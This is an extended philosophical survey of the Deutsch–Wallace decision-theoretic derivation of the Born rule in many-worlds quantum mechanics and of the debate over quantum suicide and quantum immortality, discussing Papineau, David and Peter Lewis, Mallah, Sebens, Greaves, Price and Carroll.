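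**Branching indifference** is less obvious. Wallace grants in *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), an unpublished paper he no longer necessarily endorses, that wanting as many successors as possible does not seem unreasonable. He objects that nobody could act on this wish. The agent would have to keep track of every radioactive decay and every other microscopic event that causes branching, for the rest of time, though none of these has any effect she can detect. He compares her to someone who wants to date a person with a prime number of atoms in their body. Someone with that wish would have to choose dates by other criteria, which makes it doubtful that the wish is real. The 2009 paper adds the stronger objection that quantum mechanics doesn't define a number of branches.

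Branch counting cannot satisfy both this axiom and diachronic consistency. Suppose a bet pays a prize worth 60 on one of two results. A branch counter values the bet at 30, but at 40 if the winning successor will then make a second measurement with nothing at stake.

**State supervenience** requires an agent to be indifferent between two acts that leave the world in exactly the same state. This seems almost trivial, but she might care how the world got there. Wallace first replies that the games are over quickly and she spends her winnings only afterward. He then gives an answer he considers better, which is that there is no exact sequence of branchings through time, just as there is no exact number of branches at a time, so she can't base her preferences on the sequence's fine details.

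These defenses share a weakness, because they mostly show that an agent who rejected an axiom would find it difficult or impossible to act consistently on her preferences. Wallace takes this as proof of irrationality, and compares it to a trader's inability to adopt "buy only shares that will go up" as a strategy. Someone else might conclude that a preference can be reasonable even if it is impossible to act on. A few philosophers have also defended agents who can act without difficulty on values that break the axioms.

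### The assumption hidden in the swap

*Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (Barnum, Caves and colleagues, 1999) made an early attack on the step where Deutsch swaps the prizes. It pointed out that his notation used the same symbol for the original game and the swapped one, so he set their values equal without argument. Its counterexample was a strange rule under which the first result always happens. Under this rule, the original game above certainly pays 10 and the swapped game certainly pays 30. Together they are worth 40, as the first two steps require, yet neither is worth 20. To exclude this rule, Deutsch needs a further assumption that the two games are equally valuable.

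In their view, that assumption amounts to the old principle of insufficient reason, on which someone who can't tell several possibilities apart should consider them equally likely. They added that amplitudes are only numbers attached to results at this stage of the proof. One could just as well assume that swapping is harmless for unequal amplitudes, which would make every result with a nonzero amplitude equally probable.

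Wallace replied in 2002 that this objection succeeds if measurement is a basic event that picks out one result, as in textbook quantum mechanics. Deutsch's premises would then allow it to always pick the first. On Everett's view, however, measurement is an ordinary physical process that produces both results. The same process can count as either game, depending on how we label the results, so a player who valued the two games differently would be assigning two values to one process. With unequal amplitudes, the same process can no longer count as both games, because the swap produces a different physical state.

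This answers the objection, but it limits the proof to people who already believe in many worlds. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, for example, every particle has a definite position in addition to the quantum state. Even when the two amplitudes are equal, the particle is on one side or the other, and a player who knew which side would have good reason to prefer one bet.

Barnum and colleagues also objected that Deutsch had not removed probability from his premises. Classical decision theorists had already proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will act as if she assigned probabilities to outcomes. Wallace conceded that Deutsch had neither derived the idea of probability from nothing nor shown that a branching world contains any uncertainty. But the classical result permits any probabilities that are consistent with one another, even a 99 percent chance of heads for an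 apparently fair coin, while Deutsch's theorem, if correct, determines what the probabilities must be.

Their third complaint was that a better derivation had existed since 1957. The mathematician Andrew Gleason had proved that probabilities must follow the Born rule if the probability of a result never depends on which other results the measurement could have had. Wallace answers that Gleason's theorem doesn't explain why an agent should assign probabilities to branches that all exist. Applying it to Everett's theory would still require Deutsch's decision theory and his insight about relabeling.

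While defending Deutsch, Wallace found another unstated assumption, which he named measurement neutrality. This is the assumption that a rational agent does not care how a measuring device works, as long as it measures the right thing. If a device produced one branch for spin "down" and a trillion for spin "up", a branch counter who had bet on "up" would pay a lot to use it. In 2002 Wallace could only argue that neutrality was plausible, but in the 2009 proof he derived it from the axioms.

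### Do the branches already depend on the Born rule?

Baker (2006), in *Measurement Outcomes and Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, objected to an earlier step in the argument. A bet on a quantum measurement needs branches in which to pay out, and Everettians rely on decoherence to supply them. But decoherence never removes interference completely. The state after a measurement contains two large terms that look like separate branches and some tiny terms that mix the two. Everettians ignore the tiny terms. Someone who believes in collapse can ignore them too, because a term with a very small weight is very unlikely to be the one that becomes real. An Everettian can't give that reason until she has shown that low weight means low probability, which is what the theorem is supposed to show. The argument therefore seems circular, because the theorem needs branches, and we can identify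 them only if we already accept something like the Born rule.

Baker discusses a reply he credits to the philosopher Wayne Myrvold. Terms with zero weight don't exist, so it is safe to ignore them. And since nobody can prepare a quantum state with perfect precision, a usable theory must give nearly the same predictions for states too similar for us to tell apart. Terms with almost no weight should then make almost no difference. Baker objects that an outcome with a tiny weight still occurs in some branch, and that it makes no sense to say it "approximately" fails to occur. The appeal to usable theories also takes for granted that many worlds is one of them, which is the point in dispute. He also mentions a bolder reply, which accepts the circle on the ground that circular reasoning is not always bad.

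Another argument doesn't rely on probability. The Schrödinger equation preserves the distance between two quantum states. If the actual state starts very close to one with cleanly separated branches, and both develop by the same equation, it stays equally close, so the small terms can't grow and take over. Baker's paper contains an answer to this too, which is that distance between states is only mathematical until we know that nearby states lead to similar results.

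Baker has found a real gap, but it is narrower than the word "circular" suggests. To identify branches, an Everettian has to assume that extremely small amplitudes don't matter. The theorem's conclusion is much more detailed, and includes exactly how much more a branch of weight 0.51 matters than one of weight 0.49. Deriving that conclusion from the assumption would still be an achievement. The assumption is most awkward for the weight-insensitive agent, who thinks that a good outcome counts fully however small its weight. He has no obvious justification for ignoring the tiny mixed terms, and unless he ignores them he may not be able to identify the branches.

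People still disagree about how much the theorem adds to Everett's theory. In *Is the Deutsch-Wallace theorem redundant?*, March answers critics who consider it dispensable in practice, and argues that without it Everett's theory would not predict the Born rule. Others look for different ways to derive the rule. Lela (2026), in *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight*, starts from stable records instead of rational preferences. He proves that, under certain conditions, squared amplitude is the only weight that adds up correctly when we divide records into finer ones. But such a derivation does not settle what an agent should care about, so someone deciding whether to take a lethal gamble still needs a decision-theoretic argument about what to choose.

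### Life and death as the two prizes

Wallace's dominance lemma holds whatever the two rewards are, so the better one can be life and the worse one death. Suppose an agent can choose between two gambles, surviving in branches of total weight 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. All survivors are equally well off.

To follow the steps of Wallace's proof, suppose a quantum event first creates three branches, with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Under both gambles, the agent's successor lives in the first branch and dies in the third. The gambles differ only in the middle branch, where the successor lives under the first gamble and dies under the second. After the branching but before the gamble takes effect, the successor in the middle branch prefers the first gamble because she wants to live. The other two are indifferent because the choice doesn't affect them. By diachronic consistency, the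 agent must therefore already prefer the first gamble before the branching.

By this argument, any agent who prefers certain life to certain death must also prefer more weight on the branches where she lives. Facing Tegmark's quantum gun, she must prefer one pull of the trigger, which leaves her alive in branches of weight 1/2, to ten pulls, which leave her alive in branches of weight 1/1,024. The survivors-only agent is indifferent, because the survivors are equally well off in both cases, so he must violate at least one of the axioms.

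The argument relies on a successor in the middle branch who lives long enough to have a preference. It is disputed whether the theorem also covers branches that never contain a successor.

Baker gives a reason to count death among the outcomes anyway. People have preferences about what happens after they die, which is why they write wills. An agent can likewise assign a value to a branch in which she is dead, and include that value in the sum, multiplied by the branch's weight. If only living successors counted as outcomes, the weights of the outcomes in a quantum suicide experiment with even odds would add up to 1/2 instead of 1. The weights would fall short of 1 in ordinary experiments too, because every measurement produces some branches of tiny weight in which the observer's atoms happen to fly apart.

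Wallace was more cautious in his unpublished paper of 2005. He was skeptical of the argument for quantum suicide but allowed that it might be an exception to his principles, though only for a completely selfish agent whom the losing result annihilates instantly. He thought he could set the case aside because it is unrelated to the experiments that physicists use to test quantum mechanics. This is reasonable for defending the Born rule in the laboratory, but it is not much help to someone deciding whether to accept a lethal gamble, because she needs to know whether the exception holds.

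If the theorem applies, it leaves the agent free, within limits, to decide how bad death is. Suppose she would accept a risk of death of at most 1 in 1,000 to exchange her present life for a splendid prize. On a scale where death is 0 and the prize is 1, her present life has a utility of 0.999. She should then refuse a quantum gamble for the same prize whenever the fatal branches have a total weight above 0.001, which is the same limit she would set without considering many worlds.

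Her preferences violate solution continuity, however, if she treats death as infinitely bad, so that no prize could compensate for even the smallest weight of it. The philosopher Huw Price suggested a similar attitude toward suffering, in which a person treats her successors as a just ruler treats subjects and does not let one of them suffer terribly so that the others can benefit. Wallace replies that she can come close to this attitude by giving terrible outcomes an extremely low utility, but that she cannot observe an absolute prohibition, because she would have to distinguish a weight of exactly zero from weights arbitrarily close to zero, which no physical agent can do. He adds that continuity serves mainly to keep infinite values out of the mathematics, and that someone who insists on them could still follow a more complicated version of the Born rule. Such an agent would be even less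 inclined to gamble with her life.

### Ten rounds of double or nothing

Although the theorem counts death at its full weight, it does not make anyone cautious. Consider a quantum gamble that doubles everything the agent values in branches of weight 0.51, and destroys all of it in branches of weight 0.49. With the status quo at 1 and destruction at 0, one round has an expected value of

0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02

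which is slightly better than not playing. Now let her successors play again and again, for as long as there is anything left to stake:

| Rounds | Weight of surviving branches | Value in each surviving branch | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | about 0.0012 | 1,024 | about 1.22 |
| 100 | about 6 × 10⁻³⁰ | about 10³⁰ | about 7.2 |

After ten rounds, everything she values is gone in branches that make up about 99.88 percent of the weight, but the expected value has risen by 22 percent because the few remaining branches are so good. If her utility is linear in value, meaning that twice as much value is always twice as good for her, then she should play all ten rounds and the next ninety.

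The agent's recklessness comes from her utilities, which the theorem does not constrain, rather than from many worlds. An agent with the same utilities who believed in a single world would also play, knowing that she had a 99.88 percent chance of losing everything.

Now suppose instead that her utility is the square root of value, so that each further gain matters less to her than the one before. Doubling everything then multiplies her utility by only about 1.41, and one round is worth

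0.51 × 1.41 ≈ 0.72

She refuses, and would go on refusing until the winning branches had a weight of about 0.71. She too would make the same choice in a single world. In this sense, the theorem carries over whatever attitude to risk an agent already has, as long as her utilities can express it. (It does exclude some attitudes that they cannot express, such as judging each gamble solely by its worst outcome.)

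A change of belief about physics could still affect her choice indirectly. Wallace allows that someone who comes to accept many worlds may revise her utilities. She might, for instance, take destruction more seriously once she believes that it really happens in some branches. That would make her more reluctant to play, but the revision would be her own ethical judgment, which neither the physics nor the theorem requires.

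The survivors-only agent also plays all ten rounds, but he values them at 1,024 instead of 1.22. He would play at any odds, whereas the agent with linear utility stops once the winning weight falls below 0.5.

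## The dispute from 2000 on: should the player expect to survive?

Wallace allowed that his principles might not apply to a completely selfish agent who faces instant annihilation. Philosophers have argued about that agent since 2000, when Peter J. Lewis, a philosopher of science and critic of many worlds, published "What Is It Like to Be Schrödinger's Cat?". Lewis worked out the inference to certain survival more carefully than Squires and Tegmark had, and used it as an objection to the theory. He argued that if Everett is right, people should take risks that look absurd.

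### An invitation to join the cat

Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat* (2003), describes Lewis's example before attacking it. Someone invites a player to spend an hour in the box with the cat. The box has a 50 percent chance of killing its occupants, depending on whether an atom decays, and otherwise leaves them unharmed. If she refuses, she faces a significant chance of an unpleasant but not life-threatening punishment.

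Suppose being unharmed is worth 100 to the player, being punished 60 and being dead 0, and refusing brings a 50% chance of punishment. Refusing is then worth 80. If she counts the fatal branches, getting into the box is worth 50, so she refuses. If she ignores them, it is worth 100, so she accepts. Without the threat of punishment, refusing would also be worth 100, so a player who ignored the fatal branches would be indifferent.

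Peter Lewis accepted branch weights for ordinary bets. If the player stays outside the box and bets on whether the cat will live, she will have successors who see each result, and he thought she should use the usual quantum probabilities. If she is in the box, she will have a successor for only one result, the one in which she survives. Lewis held that the relevant probabilities are relative to an observer and cover only what her successors will see, so they have to be "renormalized until they sum to one", which raises her probability of survival from 50 percent to 100 percent. He also stipulated that she doesn't care about the friends who would mourn her.

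He made the argument about the many-minds interpretation, a relative of Everett's theory that describes branching in terms of observers' minds, but he thought it applied equally to many worlds.

### One surviving branch is enough

The philosopher David Lewis agreed that a believer in many worlds should expect to survive. In a letter to Peter Lewis, reproduced in the University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction*, he traced this opinion to a magazine story he had read in about 1960. In the story, a company claims to sell travel by matter transmitter, but its machine only makes a duplicate of the traveler at the destination, and the company then kills the original. Lewis did not find this very nefarious, provided that the original died without unpleasantness. He wrote that "one surviving branch is good enough." He thought the traveler should expect to have the duplicate's experiences,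 because the original's branch would have none.

David Lewis presented the full argument in a lecture in Canberra in June 2001, "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", which was published in 2004, after his death. He argued that someone who is about to branch into life and death should not divide her expectations between experiencing life and experiencing death. There is no experience of being dead, so it "should never be expected to any degree at all". In his view, she should expect only the experiences of the surviving branches, in proportion to each branch's weight, which he called its intensity.

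But even if there is only one world, nobody will experience being dead, and people still expect to die, in the sense that they expect their experiences to stop. *Expecting Immortality* (2007), a blog post about the lecture, calls this a negative expectation. David Lewis could reply that on Everett's view the experiences never stop altogether, because some successor always has more of them. But they do stop in other branches. As the post points out, a person in a branching world is immortal, since she always survives in some branch, but she also dies many times. The claim that she can't expect to end up in a branch where she has no further experiences needs an argument, and the fact that nobody experiences being dead isn't enough to support it.

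### The terrifying corollary

Tegmark had limited guaranteed survival to a carefully designed experiment. David Lewis extended it to ordinary dangers, arguing that every cause of death is ultimately quantum mechanical and leaves some survivors, however small their weight. He concluded that a person should expect to survive forever. He called the consequence a "terrifying corollary", because nothing guarantees that the survivors will be well.

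Suppose that each decade of extreme old age leaves a person dead with weight 0.99, alive but in worse health with weight 0.0099, and alive and no worse with weight 0.0001. Those in worse health have 99 percent of the survivors' weight. After ten such decades, about 90 percent of the surviving weight belongs to successors whose health declined in every decade. David Lewis thought that an Everettian should expect something similar to the fate of Tithonus, who in Greek myth received eternal life without eternal youth. The total weight of all these survivors is only 10⁻²⁰, so someone who values branches by weight can ignore them, but they are the only futures that someone who counts only survivors can expect.

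According to Papineau, David Lewis considered this a reason to wish Everett's theory were false, not a reason to believe it was. Lewis rejected the theory because of its treatment of probability, and he tentatively preferred one in which collapse is a real physical event.

In *Should we fear quantum torment?* (2012), Aranyosi accepts for the sake of argument that survival is certain. He thinks that most of the surviving weight lies either in branches where the person never becomes very sick, or in branches where she is unconscious almost all the time, with very brief conscious moments that she does not remember. He can't tell which kind has more weight. In Bruce's book, Wallace argues that consciousness presumably depends on a large group of neurons, so even if it can't end suddenly, it can dwindle until there is practically nothing left. These replies make ordinary aging less frightening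 for an Everettian, but they don't apply to an idealized device that leaves the player either dead or perfectly well.

### What will happen, and what someone will experience

David Papineau, a British philosopher who defends many worlds, thinks neither Lewis gave a good reason for leaving out the fatal branches. A player could follow one of two principles. The first is to weigh, by probability, only the good and bad results that her successors will experience. The second is to weigh all the results by probability, including those in branches where she has no successor. Under the second principle, she should stay out of the box, as ordinary thinking also implies. Papineau looks for a reason to prefer the first.

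One reason might be that only experiences have value, so a branch in which the player is dead counts for nothing. Papineau replies that a person can reasonably care about whether his secret garden will flourish after his death, even if nobody will ever see it. And if a future is valuable because it contains his experiences, then a future without them is worse, and a decision requires only that comparison. He also points out that the same reason would apply without many worlds. In a single world, the player faces a 50 percent chance of something good and a 50 percent chance of something that supposedly does not count, so she should get into the box there too. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, so if the box is attractive on Everett's view in particular, the reason can't be that unexperienced outcomes are worthless.

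Papineau calls Peter Lewis's rescaling of the probabilities "premature renormalization". Once the hour is over, the surviving successor can be certain that she has survived, but it does not follow that the player should have been certain beforehand. Similarly, a lottery winner is certain of her win once the numbers are out, but this gave her no reason to be certain the day before. Papineau holds that the probabilities that matter for a decision are those relative to the branch in which the player makes it, where her survival has a probability of 50 percent. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects that Everett's physics contains weights but no objective probabilities, so Papineau has assumed the 50 percent figure that is in dispute.

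Papineau does find one assumption from which the death-defying conclusion would follow. Some versions of the many-minds view hold that the quantum state divides into definite branches only because minds experience it that way. If so, every branch contains a mind, and the player has no fatal branch to worry about. Peter Lewis didn't rely on this assumption, and on the usual account decoherence produces branches whether or not anyone is there. Papineau adds in a footnote that other people's minds could sustain the branch in which the player dies. On this view, she would then have reason to avoid the box but no reason to fear an action that would probably destroy all sentient life. Papineau does not find this very reassuring.

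Another of his arguments is less convincing. He thinks that if many worlds implied that we should ignore the risk of death, this would count against the theory, since evolution gave us our fear of death, presumably because it served our ancestors' interests. But natural selection favors creatures that leave many descendants. In the branches with most of the weight, those are the creatures that avoid being killed, whatever they should have expected to experience.

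Papineau (2004) replies to David Lewis in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*. He argues that the player should be certain of surviving only if she asks what she will experience next. If she asks what will happen next, whether or not anyone experiences it, she should expect the branch in which she dies exactly as much as an equally weighted branch in which she lives. Papineau sees no reason for Everettians to stop matching their expectations to branch weights in matters of life and death when that rule works everywhere else.

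This directly rejects the premise that expectation depends only on what successors will experience. It shows that an Everettian can consistently expect to die, which defeats Peter Lewis's claim that the theory commits her to entering the box. But it doesn't show that a player who adopts the other rule is mistaken. Paul Tappenden replied in 2004 that the success of branch weights in ordinary bets gives us no reason to expect them to work when the player's own life is at stake. Papineau's rule is at least simpler, and a player who follows it never has to decide whether a barely conscious successor counts as a survivor.

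### Can credence match chance?

A player who is certain of surviving appears to violate the Principal Principle, which David Lewis himself had made famous. It requires a person's confidence in a result to match her best estimate of its objective chance, unless she has inside information. The gun has a 1/2 chance of clicking, but the player is sure she will hear a click.

The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?* (2004) that there is no real conflict, because the experimenter's confidence that he will survive can match the chance of it, however branching affects him. "The experimenter will survive" is a different claim from "the spin will be up", and its chance depends on what happens to a person when the world branches. If he exists in all the later branches, the claim means that he is alive in at least one of them, so the chance is 1. If branching replaces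 him with new people, he will not survive whatever the result, so the chance is 0. If he exists only in the branch where the gun clicks, and the dead body in the other belongs to somebody else, the chance is 1/2.

This may rescue the Principal Principle, but it does not help the experimenter decide whether to play. If he exists in all the later branches, it is also certain that he is dead in at least one of them. Ćirković acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote, remarking that "he will survive" and "he will not survive" could then both be true. To base a decision on one of these certainties and ignore the other, the experimenter needs a further premise about which one matters.

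Ćirković is not a straightforward critic of quantum immortality, since he sides with Tappenden and calls Papineau's reply ad hoc. He describes that reply as a proposal to give the dead state a negative value. But Papineau only needs to assume that death is worse than survival, and he applies the same rule to lethal and ordinary gambles. The opposite view is more ad hoc, because it requires a special rule for death.

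### The weight that disappears

Vaidman held that we care about our successors in proportion to their weight, and in 2001 he applied this principle to quantum suicide. He wrote that the large measures of the worlds with dead successors are "a good reason not to play". He admitted that instant death makes the usual probabilities difficult to justify, but he thought it natural to apply them anyway because they are so well justified in a wide range of other situations. Like Papineau, he extended a rule from ordinary cases to a strange one, and a player who thinks death is a special case will not feel compelled to agree.

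In *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, Mallah (2009) tries to explain why death is not special. He had made the basic objection on a mailing list in 1998, and he published the paper partly because he feared that people might act on the idea of quantum immortality. He imagines a universe so large that many planets hold exact copies of the experimenter, all of whom play an ordinary lethal game with even odds. Half of them die, and the survival of the others does not make any copy safer.

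In this universe each copy is a separate person, whereas in a quantum branching one person has several successors. Mallah does not think this difference matters, because even the atoms in a person's body change over time and he sees no deeper fact that makes someone the same person from one moment to the next. He cares about the total amount of consciousness, which he assumes is proportional to branch weight. One pull of the trigger halves that total in both cases.

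The survivors-only player has to say that the surviving successor takes over the entire original amount. Mallah objects that a branch's contents don't depend on what happens in other branches. If the successor who hears a click counts as one full observer when the other successor is dead, she should also count as one when the other is alive. An ordinary, harmless measurement, such as measuring a particle's spin, would then double the number of observers.

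A person could accept all this and still not mind the loss. Mallah admits that utility functions aren't correct or incorrect and only describe what people want. In his experience, the defenders of quantum suicide he has questioned turn out to want more consciousness among their copies and have confused its amount with its probability. That may be true of the people he talked to, but his argument against the premise that the player should care only about branches with a living successor works only if she actually cares how much of her there will be.

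Mallah has a separate argument against immortality. Suppose that a person lives for 80 years and that her weight then halves every year. The years after 80 add up to about 1.4 years at full weight, so more than 98 percent of her conscious life comes before 80. If her weight were instead restored to its full value after every brush with death, the years after 80 would add up to infinity, and the normal lifespan would be a vanishing fraction of the total. We should then expect to find ourselves extraordinarily old, but we don't. Mallah treats the present moment as a random draw from all the moments of a life. An immortal person would also be 30 at some point, and this reasoning would then mislead her. Mallah accepts that, but replies that such moments would have a probability of zero.

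Tegmark had acknowledged that he should expect to be the oldest person on the planet if the argument for immortality were flawless. He thought that the gradual fading of consciousness solved this problem without undermining his own experiment. In 2009 Mallah hoped that Tegmark would give up the experiment too, as the physicist Don Page had. By the time of his book *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), Tegmark had changed his mind. He now holds that the experimenter should expect only the ordinary odds of survival, because her total measure is much lower after the experiment than before, and people are less likely to find themselves where they have less measure. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* still lists him among those who expect survival, citing his original article.

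The measure of surviving experimenters is certainly small, and someone who did not know the date should bet that the experiment had not happened yet. But the experimenter knows the date and is asking what comes next. For his new reason to show that she will probably die, the missing measure must also count as a share of her expectation, which David Lewis denied.

### The slowly flooding room

Suppose a quantum event with ten equally weighted results determines which of ten identical rooms a sleeping player wakes up in. One room is safe. The other nine are slowly flooding, though the water has not yet reached the floor. The player knows all this when she goes to sleep.

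Ten successors wake up in identical-looking rooms. If each reasoned that she was bound to survive because she could not experience being dead, nine of the ten would be wrong. Each should give herself a one in ten chance of being in the safe room. It is also no comfort to a successor in a flooding room that someone with her memories is safe elsewhere.

*Killer Collapse* (Sebens 2015) uses this kind of reasoning against quantum immortality. If any time passes between branching and death, several isolated copies of the player exist during that time, and only one of them will live. Sebens doubts that rationality could require each copy to be "maximally optimistic". The blog post *Expecting Immortality* had already distinguished between a successor killed before waking and one who sees death coming, and argued that the second one's brief experience should get its own share of the player's expectations.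 Mallah pointed out that the gamble is obviously bad if the deaths take several minutes. He added that faster deaths would not make it better, because the survivors would be in the same condition either way.

Sebens approached the subject through a rival to many worlds in which collapses are real, random physical events. If collapses were extremely rare, the world would branch first, and a later collapse would leave one branch and destroy the others, along with everyone in them. He imagines an experimenter who sees a result with a weight of 1/10 and can expect about 15 minutes between the measurement and the next collapse. She should be afraid, because she has only a one in ten chance of surviving it.

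Tegmark required death to come faster than the player could notice the result, but Sebens's argument requires it to come as fast as the branching itself. He thinks the interval between branching and death matters even if it is too short for the copies to have a thought, because the survivor can ask afterward how confident she should have been during it. Sebens mentions an estimate that branching takes 10⁻²³ seconds for a gram of matter in a superposition of two places a centimeter apart, and no gun could act that quickly. On this argument, even a player who agrees with David Lewis that she should expect only experiences has no reason to expect to survive any ordinary device.

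Sebens's claim about very short intervals is harder to assess than the case of the flooding rooms. A copy that exists for a millionth of a second has no beliefs, so it is odd to ask what it should believe. But if the right answer is 1/10 whether the water takes an hour or a minute, it would be surprising for the answer to jump to certainty once the delay was too short for thought. Sebens allows that the case for expecting survival has "some plausibility" if death is immediate, so he accepts that the answer might change when the delay is exactly zero. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* maintains that some physically possible catastrophes would leave no interval.

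The argument also concerns what the player should believe after the branching, but she has to decide whether to play before it. Sebens leaves open what probability of survival she should assign before the branching. Diachronic consistency can connect the two times by tying her choice to her successors' preferences. If the successors in the flooding rooms would all prefer that she had refused, and the one in the safe room has gained little, she has a reason to refuse. Wallace's proof applies to a lethal gamble only if there are such short-lived successors. Sebens and the physicist Sean Carroll have also based a derivation of the Born rule on the uncertainty that observers have after branching but before they see the result.

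### Would surviving prove anything?

Tegmark's experimenter takes ten clicks as strong evidence for many worlds. Papineau, in his reply to David Lewis, denies that they are. Many worlds guarantees a survivor, but the experimenter learns from the clicks that she is the survivor. Papineau considers that no more likely on many worlds than on any other theory.

Mallah reaches the same conclusion by counting. Suppose 200 people out of 10 billion take part in a single round with even odds. If there is one world, about 100 of them survive, and if there are many, half of the participants' total measure survives. The proportion of survivors in the population is the same on both theories, so finding oneself among them doesn't favor either. He makes an exception if the experimenter is the only observer who ever exists, because a single world would then probably contain no observers afterward. Even she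 should not play another round, because it would halve her measure again.

Sebens gives an example without any quantum mechanics. A coin toss sends a prisoner to one of two prisons, and he wakes up in cell 27 without knowing which prison he is in. Everybody in one prison is safe, but in the other, a process kills the occupants of 99 of the 100 cells overnight, chosen at random. If he is alive in the morning, he should be about 99 percent confident that he is in the safe prison. The deadly prison was certain to have one survivor, but that survivor was unlikely to be the man in cell 27. Sebens argues that, for the same reason, our survival is strong evidence against a theory on which collapses constantly destroy branches.

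The example works because the prisoner can identify himself by his cell number before anyone dies. If the player never exists in the fatal branch, even for a moment, it is less clear what corresponds to the cell number. Papineau's reply is therefore most persuasive in cases where the delay argument already applies.

### Wallace's concession and Carroll's losers

In *The Emergent Multiverse*, Wallace writes that the reasons for expecting survival "do not really withstand close inspection". He agrees with Papineau that an agent should form expectations about what will happen, and adds that if the impossibility of experiencing death were a reason not to expect it, nobody should expect to die in a single world either. That refutes David Lewis's remark taken by itself, but it overlooks the fact that in a branching world, unlike a single one, the player also has a successor who lives. Wallace concedes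 that because death is philosophically complicated, his objections "fall short of being a knock-down refutation".

Deutsch is similarly cautious. He has said that the argument for quantum suicide requires the additional assumption that a decision-maker should ignore histories in which she is absent, and he guesses that this assumption is false. So neither of the two people behind the decision theorem treats it as proof that the survivors-only player is irrational. The theorem assumes that her preferences cover all branches, and she disputes this.

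Carroll focuses on what the player should care about. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* reports that his book *Something Deeply Hidden* (2019) starts from the fact that many people find the prospect of sudden oblivion upsetting in itself, apart from any grief it would cause. If all the branches are equally real, the player has no reason to disregard those in which she dies. He also compares the gamble to an even bet in which one successor loses a dollar and another wins a million. After the branching they are different people, so the loser is no better off because the other has won. Likewise, a survivor's existence does not compensate the versions of the player who die.

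This is a good answer to David Lewis's "Who needs two?", because it rejects the idea that one successor's life can stand in for another's. But if it meant that gains in one branch can never justify losses in another, it would rule out almost every bet, including the one for a million dollars, which most people would gladly take. The player has to weigh her successors' interests against one another before they exist. Carroll's point that those who die belong in the calculation is most persuasive when they live long enough to know that they have lost, as in the flooding rooms. When death is instantaneous, the point depends on the player's own wish, before the branching, not to have a future that ends.

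## Values that ignore branch weight or count only survivors, and what they cost

An agent who is about to branch must weigh her successors' interests against one another before any of them exists. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, proposes that the agent should care about each successor in proportion to the weight of its branch. This rule leads to the same choices as Deutsch and Wallace's decision theorem, but makes clear that the dispute is about what to care about. It also invites the objection that no one has to care in that proportion.

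### Weight as a degree of care

In Greaves's example, an agent who likes chocolate and hates olives must decide whether to sign a form. Somebody will then measure a particle's spin. If she has signed, her successor who sees "up" must eat olives and her successor who sees "down" gets chocolate. If she hasn't, nobody eats anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1 to her, olives −1 and nothing 0, and "down" has weight 0.7. Signing is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, so she signs.

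Wallace held at the time that such an agent should feel uncertain about what she will see. Greaves disagrees, because the agent knows that she will see "up" and that she will see "down", and there is no further fact for her to be ignorant of. Asking "which will I see?" wrongly assumes a single successor, much as asking "where exactly is the electron?" assumes an exact position. So in Greaves's view, the figure of 0.7 measures how much the agent cares about the successor who gets the chocolate, not how confident she is.

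The reason to care about both successors comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is that some later person has the right mental and causal connections to you. If those connections are all that ever made your future matter to you, then having two such successors gives you two futures to care about. Wallace gives the same answer to a skeptic who complains that the winnings go only to copies of the agent. He replies that an ordinary person's future self is also connected to that person only by relations of this kind. Greaves adds that, if it helps, the agent can think of a heavier branch as containing more successor, so that "more of my future lies that way".

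On Greaves's account, a lethal gamble looks bad even if being dead is no misfortune in itself. If the fatal branches have a weight of 0.9, the surviving successors get only a tenth of the agent's concern. An agent who counts only survivors has to care ten times as much about those successors because the others are dead, and the account gives no reason to do so.

### Fairness between branches

Greaves doesn't think the decision theorem forces anyone to care about branches in proportion to their weight. She accepts that rule as close to a basic principle and compares it to ordinary prudence. A man who doesn't care about his own future isn't contradicting himself, and perhaps no argument would move him, but we still think he has reason to look after it. Papineau had argued in 1996 that the use of ordinary probability in decisions is no better justified, because people want good results and nobody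 has satisfactorily explained why they should therefore choose whatever makes good results probable.

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, replies that in a single world we can explain why people care less about unlikely outcomes. A patient about to have a safe operation gives little thought to the version of himself who wakes up maimed, because he is confident that no such person will exist. On Everett's view, that person certainly will exist. A low branch weight is no reason to doubt that he exists, so Price asks what else about it could justify caring less about him. Price doesn't think it helps to say that there is less of the maimed man, if the man is real and in pain.

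Price illustrates this with a swimmer who loses his right leg to a shark. A clinic offers to copy his left leg and attach the copy, and he accepts the small risks. Then he learns that the clinic copies the whole patient and takes the leg from the copy, who wakes up legless in another ward. Price would be much less happy to gain a leg by taking it from a twin than by taking some risk himself. Hearing that the other ward was in a branch of very low weight wouldn't comfort him.

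If choosing among branches is like choosing for a group of people, adding up benefits may be the wrong method. Price considers a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second option makes nobody worse off, but many people would consider it unjust. Greaves replied at a conference in 2007 that justice concerns the claims of different people, whereas the agent's successors in the branches are all the agent herself. Price thinks this is irrelevant, because decision theory concerns what the agent values when she chooses. A parent who wants to benefit a group of children equally need not start to favor one of them after learning that he will be reincarnated as that child.

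A defender of the theorem can object that the fair-minded agent violates diachronic consistency. If the seven children are in seven different branches, six of her successors would prefer the second will and the seventh wouldn't mind, so she ought to prefer it too. Price replies that this begs the question. The axiom assumes that everything she values is inside individual branches, but she also values how the branches compare, which is a feature of the whole quantum state. If Everett is right, the whole state is real, and a rational agent may have preferences about anything real.

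Such preferences are coherent, but Price's examples don't support ignoring weight. Price himself remarks that whenever he forms an intention, some of his successors fail to carry it out. By the same reasoning, an ordinary operation leaves the patient legless in some branch, and so does staying at home. If it were wrong to harm any successor, however low the weight, every option would be wrong. An agent who disregards harms below some small weight accepts that weight matters and can dispute only how much.

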